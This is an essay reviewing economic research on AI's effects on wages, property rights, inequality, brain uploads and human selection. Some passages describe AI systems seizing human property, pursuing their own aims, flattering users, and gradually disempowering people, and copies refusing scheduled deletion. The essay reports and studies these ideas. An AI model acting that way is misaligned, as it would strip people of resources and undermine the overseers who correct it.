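The wage is then 0.6 × A × (R/L)^0.4. If AI multiplies effective labour, L, by 1,000 with A and R unchanged, the wage falls to 1,000^−0.4, or about 6 percent, of its old level. Productivity, A, would have to rise about sixteenfold to restore it.

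| Effective labour multiplied by | Wage, if productivity stays the same | Rise in productivity that would restore the wage | Rent of the fixed resource, if productivity stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% of old level | 2.5 times | 4 times old level |
| 1,000 | 6% | 16 times | 63 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 250 times | 4,000 times |

Even that sixteenfold rise would only restore the amount of ordinary goods a wage could buy. Higher productivity raises rents as much as wages, so after a thousandfold increase in labour, a day's pay would still rent only a thousandth as much land as before. Workers could then afford to eat only if farmers could grow food on very little land, or if something kept machines from bidding for farmland.

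With the same numbers, the result is very different for people who own land. If everyone owned an equal share of it, and labour increased a thousandfold with no gain in productivity, each person's combined income from wages and rent would be about 25 times what it was before, even if people received nothing from the machines' own work.

### Are people too different from AI to share the horses' fate?

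Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, replied that Barnett had wrongly treated AI as a perfect substitute for people. To be one, AI would have to outperform people by the same factor at every job. If an AI system can do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, a person who does economics frees the AI to write programs, and the more AI there is, the more this division of labour helps. Tabarrok thought horses had lost out because engines were close to perfect substitutes for them.

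He conceded that pay could still fall if AI made the things people produce so abundant that their prices collapsed. But he expected technology and investment to raise pay, as they have for farmers, who make a living selling cheap food because tractors let each of them grow so much. He also expected people to own the AI systems and to spend much of the proceeds on other people's work, as they already do on restaurants and health care.

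Being an imperfect substitute protects workers less than it might seem. In the first example, the machine was 100 times better than the person at drafting contracts but only ten times better at packing crates, and the person's wage still fell with the machine's rent. How easily companies can make more machines matters more. Because companies can copy AI systems much faster than people can raise and train workers, AI that is even slightly cheaper at some job can soon take over all of it. Tractors raised farmers' pay partly because tractors needed drivers. Tabarrok's point about ownership seems stronger, but it doesn't help someone who has only labour to sell.

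### A wage tied to the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) worked out what people would earn in the long run if AI could do any job given enough computing power, and if the supply of computing power grew without limit. Some jobs might require a huge amount of it. For example, an AI therapist might need to be far more capable than a human one to make up for lacking a human touch.

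Restrepo, an economist at Yale, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food or doing science, is work the economy needs more and more of to keep growing. Supplementary work is valued too, but the economy can grow without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics. In his model, AI ends up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, they couldn't keep up with demand, and its price would rise until automating it became profitable. People may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves.

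A worker who does a job then earns as much as the computing needed to replace them could produce elsewhere. If replacing a carpenter takes ten units of computing, and each unit could produce $3 of other goods in an hour, the carpenter earns $30 an hour. People who do supplementary work that AI doesn't do earn less than their replacement cost, since otherwise employers would automate the job. In either case, wages have a ceiling that doesn't rise as the economy grows.

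As computing grows, labour's share of total income therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that the human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10^54. At the higher figure, eight billion brains would perform 8 × 10^27 operations per second. If workers earned the value of the computing needed to replace them, they would receive less than one part in 10^26 of total income.

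Labour's share of output can become tiny without workers' incomes becoming tiny. Suppose workers produce 100 units of goods and computers also produce 100, so labour gets half. If computers later produce 9,900 units, labour's share falls to 1 percent, but workers still get their 100 units.

Restrepo proves the stronger claim that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Suppose a representative group of workers withdrew to a zone without AI and produced things the old way. They would make what they used to make, and the outside economy would lose output equal to their wages there. A competitive economy already uses its workers as productively as it can, so moving them cannot increase total output. They must therefore have earned at least as much outside as they could make in the zone.

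The proof assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs farmland and electricity, it has to outbid the AI economy for them, and the guarantee fails. Restrepo thought the danger was limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argued, combined wages and rents would still rise, and people own the land as well as their labour. In the landowner illustration, rents more than made up for lost wages, but only because everybody owned some land.

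### Why wages could collapse early

Korinek and Suh (2024) found in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that wages could collapse before machines could do everything. They divide work into small tasks, all of them necessary for output, which machines take over in order of complexity. At first, automation raises wages because workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. But as automation continues, the economy has to spread its capital over more tasks, and workers crowd into the few that remain. Eventually, each human-only task has more workers than each automated task has machines. Some workers then go back to competing with machines, and every worker's pay falls to what a machine earns.

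With *K* units of capital and *L* workers, where one unit of capital can do as much as one worker, this happens once the automated share of tasks reaches

K / (K + L).

The threshold is one-half if there are equal amounts of capital and labour, and ten-elevenths, or about 91 percent, if there is ten times as much capital as labour. In an example with ten times as much capital, wages rise steeply until machines do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent. When wages reach their lowest point, people are still doing the last 9 percent of tasks, which no machine can do.

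Investment can delay or reverse the collapse in wages, since more capital raises the threshold. Korinek and Suh simulated several scenarios. If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse shortly before the 20 years are up. With the settings they chose, wages finish at a little over a third of their starting level, while the economy goes on to grow by 18 percent a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate, wages collapse but start growing again around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

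A fixed resource makes it much harder for wages to recover. In one simulation, Korinek and Suh gave such a resource a tenth of all income and let automation proceed at a historically normal pace, with some tasks always left for people. Wages still peaked after about ten years, and after about 25 years labour was no longer scarcer than machines. Society could keep labour scarce by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

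Workers gain in Restrepo's model and lose in Korinek and Suh's largely because the comparisons have different starting points. Restrepo compares the AI economy with one that has no computing at all. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, a worker after full automation earns exactly what one would earn with no machines, so the two results are compatible. But workers today earn more than that because they have machines that can't yet run without them, and they could lose this advantage. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly consider it unclear whether workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation.

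Thompson and colleagues also doubted that full automation would come soon. They cited an estimate that, for many jobs computer vision can already do, hiring people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Their other main example was ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules. In August 2025, the best AI score was 16 percent, against a human average of 62 percent, and they thought that beating people at such tasks might take many orders of magnitude more computing. By late 2026, the best AI systems scored well above that average.

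### Living as an owner

If people can't live on wages, they might live on rents, dividends and interest. How much property they would need depends on what happens to the cost of living. Suppose somebody's basic needs cost $10,000 a year and investments return 10 percent. If prices stay the same, $100,000 is enough to live on forever. If the cost of food and housing rises by 8 percent a year because machines are bidding for land and energy, they would need $500,000, since most of the return has to be reinvested to keep up with rising costs. If the cost rises by 10 percent a year, matching the return, no sum will last forever.

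Rising land prices don't make it harder for someone who owns a house and a field to go on living there, though a land tax or a debt could force them to sell. A tenant with a modest pension fund could be ruined if the boom that made the fund grow also raised the rent beyond what they could afford.

Most people own far too little to live on, and wealth could become more unequal. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would make inequality grow indefinitely unless governments redistributed wealth. The rich save more and get better returns. In the past, this advantage was limited because capital was of little use without workers, so labour became more valuable as the rich accumulated capital. Robots that can operate equipment themselves would remove that limit. In Patel's summary, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors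 would end up owning all the galaxies.

The economist Brian Albrecht complained in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that this debate mixes several separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax on capital. The conclusion holds only if each question has a particular answer. But people without property would be in trouble well before wealth reached the extremes discussed in this debate.

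Governments could support these people with transfers. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and distributing the income from it. An economy that grew by 18 percent a year could easily afford this. But people would depend on a government that no longer needed their work, and owners would depend on the same government to protect their property.

### Would anyone respect the property of people who do nothing?

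Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, thinks AI systems would have their own reasons to leave human property alone. He makes the argument in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview with Daniel Filan. He says everything in Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. They don't, partly because everyone else would see that their own property might be taken next, and people stop building when they expect to lose what they build.

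Assadi illustrates the damage confiscation can do with Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks seized nearly all the land and factories. Industrial output fell by about 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. If AI systems owned property and relied on contracts, he argues, they would not want to risk a similar collapse by robbing people.

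Filan objected that Alaskans work, whereas if people produced nothing, AI systems could confiscate property only from the useless, and no productive AI would have reason to worry. Assadi answered that productive AI systems would soon become obsolete themselves. An older system with some savings, like a worker who hopes to retire, would not want a rule that the useless lose everything.

This answer works only if AI systems become obsolete while still owning things and caring about keeping them. Filan pointed out that owners might be able to upgrade an AI system in ways that wouldn't work on a person, so it might never become obsolete. AI systems might also find it easy to take people's property while respecting each other's. British settlers took almost all the land of the Aboriginal Tasmanians in the nineteenth century but continued to respect one another's titles, evidently without expecting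 to lose their own land next.

In *The case for AI property rights*, the essay behind the interview, Assadi acknowledges that AI systems might switch to an arrangement that gives property rights only to AI, only to AI systems that are superhumanly good at coordinating, or only to a single superintelligence. His argument works only if AI systems would lose more than they gained by switching. They would lose the most while people and AI had many investments in common and AI systems distrusted one another.

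A related proposal, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would give AI systems the right to make contracts and own property so that they could trade peacefully with people. Assadi says this relies on AI still wanting human labour, for example to maintain data centres. His own version doesn't depend on AI wanting human labour, so it would apply to people who could no longer earn anything, but it gives AI less reason to keep the peace. Under both proposals, AI systems would also have their own money and might bid against people for land.

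### Losing control a little at a time

People could also keep their legal property but slowly lose the power to defend it or to buy what they need. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any AI trying to seize power. In their view, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because neither can run without people. Workers receive about 60 percent of US output and consumers buy about 70 percent of it, so companies mostly make things that people want. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and people can refuse.

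Governments that live on oil revenue show what can happen when this dependence weakens. They don't need to tax their citizens, so they can ignore them, and they can spend the oil money on keeping the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. It might also have AI police that could stop protests before they started and would not refuse orders to fire on protesters.

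Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. These roughly match Bostrom's marginalisation and elimination. In the relative case, people stay comfortable but direct an ever smaller part of the economy. In the absolute case, they can't meet their basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might stop making expensive things for people because other customers paid more. Food could become unaffordable even while entertainment was nearly free.

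Kulveit and colleagues expect trouble in one institution to spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on lobbying, as tobacco companies did. Harmful ideologies might also last longer. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually declined along with them, but it could survive their decline if AI systems can spread it.

For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues don't think transfers would solve the problem. If everyone lived on a payment from the state, the state would gain power over citizens just as it lost its main reason to listen to them. People could still vote, but they would have fewer ways to punish a government that ignored them. Oil money hasn't had this effect everywhere, however. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the institutions a country has when the money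 arrives matter a great deal.

A critic on the Alignment Forum replied in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people as a whole would keep economic power even if they lost their wages. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AI systems earn wages, competition from new copies may keep those wages close to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. The critic expected power to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. The critic also asked how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of AI companies, would lose control if they had honest AI advisers to warn them and were few enough to strike a deal.

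This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would be disempowered, unless AI is working against its owners. It is much less reassuring for people who are not owners. The leaders may also have less freedom than the critic assumes, since they already spend much of their time doing whatever keeps a company growing or a state strong. The point about AI owning nothing is also hard to reconcile with Assadi's plan to protect human property by letting AI own some.

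The critic also wrote a version of the argument that survives most of these objections. In it, perhaps 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds more adapt their products. People get ahead by using AI systems that sometimes pursue their own aims, and come to believe that this is fine. They prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. More cautious investors keep their share of the economy for a while, but there are fewer of them each year. People's share of the world's resources dwindles even though nobody takes anything by force.

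*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism, that forecasts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is questionable if institutions are decaying. An economy that could no longer keep its power stations running or its chip factories supplied would have trouble producing more AI. Such a breakdown might stop AI from weakening people's economic position further, but it would also put them in danger.

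The critic's most hopeful point was that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, possibly with AI's help. But people would become less able to respond as time passed. Strikes work only while employers need workers, and soldiers can refuse orders only while armies still use human soldiers. A secure right to an income or a piece of land would be much easier to win before machines replaced those workers and soldiers.

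## Which people would do best in work, and which would be copied as software?

People who do well in an economy full of machines are fitter, in the evolutionary sense, only if they also have more surviving children who inherit whatever made them successful. The people who gain from AI at work today may therefore have no effect on what later generations are like. In an economy of uploads, or people copied as software, the most employable people would become the most numerous, because an upload that earned more than its upkeep could spend the difference on another copy with exactly the same talents and temperament.

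### Who is gaining at work

Early research on chatbots suggested that less skilled workers would gain most, because the software helped them with coding, copywriting and data analysis that experts could already do. But that research mostly compared people who already had jobs. Later studies, which also look at hiring, are less encouraging for beginners.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the payrolls of a fixed set of US firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work language models could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the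 others, at 89 percent of its old level instead of 110. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent.

The firms mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Where people use it as an aid, employment held steady or rose, especially for experienced workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the same economists suggest that AI is good at applying written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn from practice.

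They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they allow for differences in education, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But the gap grew from 15 to 19 percent between July 2025 and June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so expensive borrowing is an unlikely explanation.

Other evidence is mixed. According to the review in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found that firms adopting AI slowed their hiring of juniors, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI was not the main reason for falling early-career employment in Denmark. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compares 281 cognitive occupations in the United States. Occupations in which people carry out more routine tasks had slower employment growth from 2019 to 2025, but faster growth in average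 pay. Average pay can rise because the lowest-paid workers have left, so this doesn't show that any individual's pay rose. A separate test found no effects by seniority, though it didn't measure hiring directly.

Formal education may also be losing some of its value. In Beijing, greater exposure to generative AI was associated with lower wages and a smaller premium for skill, according to *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026). The paper's proposed explanation is that AI lets more people do work that once set graduates apart, which increases competition for the same jobs.

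So experienced workers seem to be doing better than beginners, although it is uncertain how much better and how much of the difference is due to AI. These studies cover employees, but people who live on shares or rent can gain from AI even if their own skills stop being useful.

### Would adaptable people be safe?

Adapting quickly or learning to work with AI will probably help people in their next job, and many expect those who do so to fare best. But a skill protects its owner only until machines acquire it too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a software engineering test on which AI scores rose from 4.4 to 71.7 percent between 2023 and 2024, much less time than a student needs to finish a degree.

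The table compares two hypothetical people who start learning a new skill on the same day. One needs six months and the other needs two years. It shows how long each can earn a living from the skill before machines do the work more cheaply.

| Time until machines take over the work | Earning time, quick learner | Earning time, slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 19.5 years | 18 years |
| 5 years | 4.5 years | 3 years |
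| 2.5 years | 2 years | 6 months |
| 6 months | None | None |

When skills last for decades, a quick learner does only slightly better than a slow one. As machines improve faster, adaptability becomes more valuable, until the quick learner earns for four times as long as the slow one. Beyond that point, adaptability becomes useless because machines learn the work before either person does. The rewards for adaptability could therefore rise for a long time and then quickly vanish.

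Skill with AI may also stop being an advantage. If most people learn the same tools, knowing them no longer sets anyone apart, much as in the explanation for Beijing's wages. The tools may become easier to use, too.

Practical experience looks safer for now. Firms that hire few beginners will have fewer experienced people later, which could make today's experienced workers scarce and well paid for a while. But their advantage would last only until machines could learn from practice. One machine's experience can be copied to all the others, which isn't possible with a worker's 20 years of experience.

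### Why a few people might supply most of the copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people could make such copies of themselves. He assumed that scientists would learn to copy a brain piece by piece before they understood intelligence well enough to design it. Similarly, programmers can move a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how the whole program works.

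His main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about having copies. Somebody offers to lend a copy the money for its hardware, which it will repay from its wages. She agrees, provided the copy would find its life worth living. She keeps agreeing to such offers until the growing number of copies pushes the wage down to the lowest she would accept. Most uploads might refuse, but this would make little difference if a few agreed and didn't band together to keep wages up. There would be more contract lawyers than before, but many of the old ones would be out of work, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of her.

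Copying makes small differences in ability matter much more. Suppose one upload drafts ten contracts an hour and another drafts nine, and each costs $1 an hour to run. A contract costs 10 cents from the first and about 11 cents from the second. Customers would still need the second if the first could work only a limited number of hours. But if anyone can rent another copy of the first, no one has a reason to pay more for the second.

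Training costs add to the advantage of large families of copies, which can share them. Hanson told Gizmodo that an upload's wage would fall to the cost of its hardware, its share of the training cost, and whatever extra it took to make two productive uploads compete for the job. If training costs $100,000 and each copy works for 10,000 hours, a single copy has to earn $10 an hour to cover the training. With 1,000 copies made after training, each has to earn only one cent an hour to cover it. A person who needs $5 an hour for food and rent can't compete with an upload that costs $1.01 an hour.

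In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 people had been scanned for work and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds were available. Most wages would go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, or about one in eight million people alive today. He didn't expect copies of a single person to do all the work, partly because a large group of them would think too much alike for some creative work.

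Talent would get these people copied more often, but it would not raise each copy's pay by much. A lawyer earns more than a janitor today partly because fewer people can do the job. Once employers could copy the best lawyer, she would be no scarcer than the janitor. In a passage reprinted by Econlib, Hanson therefore expected employers to hire relatively more lawyers and fewer janitors.

### What sort of person would multiply?

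As wages fell, the uploads who multiplied would be capable people who were also willing to work for very little and who valued life even when it was hard. They would have to learn new trades quickly and get along with people like themselves. Hanson thought the values of the few most extreme early uploads would soon dominate, because lenders would seek out the people most likely to repay.

An upload that disliked being copied would have few copies. One that copied itself at every opportunity because it enjoyed the company would have many at first, but would waste money on copies that didn't earn back their cost. Hanson expected selection in the long run to favour the values that brought a family of copies the highest financial return on everything it spent, including training and leisure. Play would survive only as far as it helped with work. Children would be a poor investment, since a copied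 adult could start work immediately.

Attitudes to death would matter too. Some people would refuse to make a copy that was likely to run out of money and lose its hardware. Others would see that loss as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, and Hanson expected these people to multiply. He later predicted that short-lived copies would do most work, each made at the start of a working day and ended or retired by its close. This would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever the copies had learned would be lost.

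Hanson also used the traits of today's productive workers to predict that uploads would tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted, religious and married, would get up early, and might work 12 hours a day. This list is less convincing than the argument about wages. Productive people may find it easier to marry, in which case choosing married people for scanning would add nothing. A trait that distinguishes good workers from average ones also may not distinguish the best thousand from the next thousand.

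The outcome would also depend on who chose the brains to copy. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in Econlib (2016) that people would at first make that choice and decide what conditions the copies woke up in. Since few people would regard the copies as human, he expected most copies to be "effectively slaves". Their owners might value obedience more than ambition. In the book that Caplan was criticising, Hanson had accepted that slavery was possible but thought it would bring little profit, since copies who weren't enslaved would work for little more than their upkeep. That would remove one motive for enslaving them, though owners might still prefer workers who couldn't quit.

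None of this would make people with the winning traits more common among biological humans. Hanson expected the first scans to destroy the brain, so someone whose copies became a billion workers might die childless on the day of the scan.

### The people nobody copies

Most people would have no place in the labour market, but Hanson did not expect them to be poor. If they owned shares in the companies that made hardware or lent money to uploads, they could stop working and still get richer. He told people who didn't want many copies to expect to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage".

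If the whole economy doubled every three weeks and the wealth of biological people doubled every four, biological people would be about 8,000 times richer after a year. The economy would have grown about 165,000-fold, so their share of it would be a twentieth of what it had been. They would be marginalised in Bostrom's sense, but with a high standard of living. Someone who started with no property would still have none. Hanson suggested that people buy shares and land before uploads arrive, or trade part of their future wages for such assets, but many people today could not save much however early they were warned.

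Like Assadi, he thought uploads would hesitate to rob one group for fear of being next. He added that friendship protects people too. Short people could in theory kill all the tall people tonight, but they have tall friends. He thought the best protection was for uploads and ordinary people to live, work and trade together, though that gets harder if one side thinks a thousand times faster than the other.

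Hanson opposed delaying uploads, partly because he thought a delay would be unfair. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned could fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance. But a delay would also give people without property more time to acquire some, which would matter more to most of them than a slightly better chance of being copied.

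### Groups of loyal copies

Even the most productive individuals might lose to organized groups of related uploads. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour such groups if their members were ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He called these groups superorganisms, by analogy with ant colonies.

A person's productivity varies a great deal with sleep, boredom and distraction. A group could gain an advantage by saving an upload at its most productive moment, starting a copy from that state for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. A loyal upload would accept being deleted, which one that cared mainly about its own survival would try to avoid.

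A group could also teach the same subject to thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best student as the parent of the next generation, and delete the rest. It could test its members' loyalty thoroughly, then replace each member with a fresh copy before experience changed that member's values. Members could agree not to flood the market with copies, which would keep their wages above subsistence and leave money for more experiments.

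In a market where most uploads barely cover their costs, such gains could decide which ones survive. If an hour of computing costs $1, an independent upload that earns $1.10 from it can keep running. But if a group can earn $1.50 from the same hour, it can bid the price up to $1.40 and still make a profit, and the independent upload can no longer afford to run.

Shulman applied the same reasoning to war. Suppose a country could destroy its rival with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of its own inhabitants. People who cared about their own survival would be appalled, while a superorganism might see the losses as routine deletions. If it could still double its numbers every three weeks, it would recover in about ten weeks.

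Recruits for such groups may already exist. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman acknowledges that surviving one's own replacement is not quite the same as living on in a sibling copy. But some people who regard deletion as death might still accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

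Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that loyalty takes a lot of resources to maintain. Families and small firms share values much more closely than nations do, which suggests that larger groups need more resources to maintain it. Copies sent to different jobs would adapt to them, and there might be no way to merge what they had learned into one mind. A group that kept restarting one master copy would have a worker who was good on average but worse at each task than a specialist. He thought property and contracts could provide most of the benefits with fewer resources, since an upload could agree before copying that the copy's life would end when it could no longer earn enough to support itself.

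Hanson's reply is strongest against very large groups. He accepted that copies with the same training would find it somewhat easier to agree on values. A superorganism could also keep a separate master copy for each trade, though these would diverge more from one another. The dispute makes little difference to people looking for work, because a few families of copies take nearly all the jobs in either version.

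Shulman hoped loyal copies might also help end the competition. They could monitor treaties and staff a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. But they could also support a permanent dictatorship, so he wanted people to choose and test the first uploads for benevolence as well as productivity.

### Would uploads arrive in time?

Hanson's account depends on uploads arriving before other AI can do most human work. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that at past rates of progress, AI built by the usual methods should take centuries to reach that point. He also expected uploads to take back many mental tasks that people had recently lost to computers. Instead, ordinary AI has taken over more mental tasks.

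Brain copying has advanced too, but from a much lower level. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual fly walking, cleaning its head and feeding. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separated what scientists had measured from what they had assumed. The wiring map came from a real fly and covered 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. But a wiring map doesn't give the strength of each connection or how it changes with learning. A 2024 model built on this map estimated strengths from the number of contacts and gave every neuron the same firing threshold. An employer who wanted to copy a particular lawyer would need the information such a map leaves out, because her training lies partly in the connections that changed as she learned.

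The nearest attempt at simulating a human brain is cruder still. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of normal speed. They had to guess how the neurons connected from a brain scan a million times too coarse to show single cells. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, which describes this work, still calls it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a 2008 roadmap put the chance at about 50 percent by 2064. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on this goal.

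If other kinds of AI arrive before uploads, the world's best contract lawyer may never be copied, because customers will already have a cheaper AI lawyer. Much of Hanson's economic reasoning would still apply. A company trains a model once, spreads the cost over a huge number of copies, and lowers the price until few competitors can match it. A few AI models could therefore fill most jobs, as a few families of uploads could, but the models wouldn't be copied from people. In either case, Hanson recommended depending less on wages and owning more.

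### Would the copies cooperate, and would the law let them?

If uploads arrived, copies might not stay as useful as their originals. Hanson expected minds to become inflexible after a few centuries of experience, so older uploads would have to retire. He also thought a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different from the rest, as twins who live together do. Restarting a copy from a saved state would slow these changes, but the copy would lose whatever it had learned since the save.

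A copy might also decide that it didn't owe a loan its original had agreed to, or refuse to end on schedule. Lenders could then deny credit to the whole family. Over many rounds of copying, families that often broke such agreements would multiply more slowly, so breaking them would protect an individual copy better than uploads in general. A stolen copy would be much worse off. Hanson feared that pirates might copy it millions of times and torture the copies into working.

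Governments could forbid or limit copying, or set a minimum wage for uploads. Hanson doubted that national bans would last, because uploads would eventually appear somewhere else. Shulman worried that a country with fewer restrictions would soon become too powerful to resist. If its economy doubled every three weeks, it would grow about 400-fold in six months. But growth that fast requires factories, power stations and a lot of computing hardware, so a ban would be easier to enforce while only a few countries could build what uploads need.

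Hanson preferred to tax uploads and give the money to people who had lost their wages. He acknowledged that, if each copy counts as a person, this plan would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

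## Which people would leave the most descendants?

Among people with living bodies, fitness depends on how many children they leave and how closely those children resemble them, regardless of how much the parents earn.

### How quickly could a trait spread?

Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a formula called the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

*S*, the selection differential, is the gap between the average parent and the average member of the population, with each parent counted once per child. The heritability, *h²*, is the share of the differences between people that comes from genes whose effects add up, so parents pass them on reliably. *R* is the change in the population's average over one generation.

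Suppose that people who learn new trades easily have slightly more children in an economy full of machines, so that the average parent is 0.1 standard deviations above the general average in this talent. If its heritability is 0.3, the average rises by 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03 standard deviations, per generation. A rise of one standard deviation then takes about 33 generations, or some 930 years at 28 years per generation. If the talent follows a bell curve, the average person would by then learn new trades as easily as someone who now outranks 84 percent of the population.

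Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, 800 to 4,000 generations of AI would pass in that time. People with the talent would have to keep having extra children because of it throughout that period, but machines might learn the new trades within decades. If the advantage lasted only one human generation, the average would shift by 0.03 standard deviations and then stop.

Selection is also limited when most people have families of similar size. Leaving aside deaths in childhood, S equals the trait's correlation with number of children times the standard deviation of family size, divided by average family size. In figures from *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (Henneberg and Rühli, 2026), the standard deviation was about half the average family size in a nineteenth-century Polish village and a third of it among 31 schoolteachers in a Polish town in 1978. An S of 0.1 would therefore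 require a correlation of about 0.2 among the villagers and 0.3 among the teachers, which is high for a single trait.

A disaster could cause the same change much faster. If only people with above-average talent had children, S would be 0.8, and the change would take about four generations. No ordinary human trait is currently under selection that strong.

### Schooling and family size

Some of the best measurements of selection in living people concern schooling. A person's polygenic score for education adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, and partly predicts how long that person will stay in education. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) compared these scores with family size among 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. Women averaged 2.84 children, and each additional standard deviation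 in score was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men.

Most of the difference came from timing. Women started their families about seven months later for each standard deviation increase in score. The link between score and family size disappeared when the researchers excluded children born to mothers aged 21 or younger. Higher scores went with fewer children even among women who had only the minimum schooling, so time spent at university doesn't fully explain the link. Kong and colleagues suspect that the score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and put off rewards.

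The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, so a fall of one standard deviation would take a thousand years. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling. If the rest behaves in the same way, the total could be falling nearly three times as fast, which Kong and colleagues equate to a loss of 0.3 IQ points per decade. But measured IQ rose about ten times as fast, by about 3 points per decade, between 1932 and 1978, according to an analysis they cite, probably because living conditions and schools improved. Kari Stefansson, the senior researcher on the Icelandic study, noted in deCODE genetics' announcement of the results that education levels had also kept rising for decades despite the genetic trend.

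Selection in Britain seems to run the same way. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 people. Scores that predicted higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children. The effects were small overall and typically several times as large in the poorest households as in the richest. They generally reversed among women who had their first child at 22 or later.

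The British sample consists of volunteers, who are not typical of the country. When Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui corrected for this, the effects grew by 48 percent on average, which shows how much the estimates depend on who takes part. Everyone in the sample was born before 1970, so they had mostly finished having children before chatbots existed.

A polygenic score also doesn't measure inborn ability. According to the 2025 review *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, the best scores for schooling explain 12 to 16 percent of the differences in education among Europeans. About half of that reflects both the resources that cluster in families and people's tendency to choose partners like themselves.

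Selection can even favor opposite traits in men and women. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) reports that women with only primary education had the most children throughout the period studied. They averaged 0.4 more children than women with higher education, and nearly one more among women born in 1959. But among men born since the 1950s, the most educated generally had the most children. The men's pattern may come partly from gaps in the register, which omits a father if the mother doesn't name him, because the omitted fathers may tend to have little schooling. If the pattern is real, selection in men could offset much of the selection in women against genes that raise education in both sexes.

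### What if time had no price?

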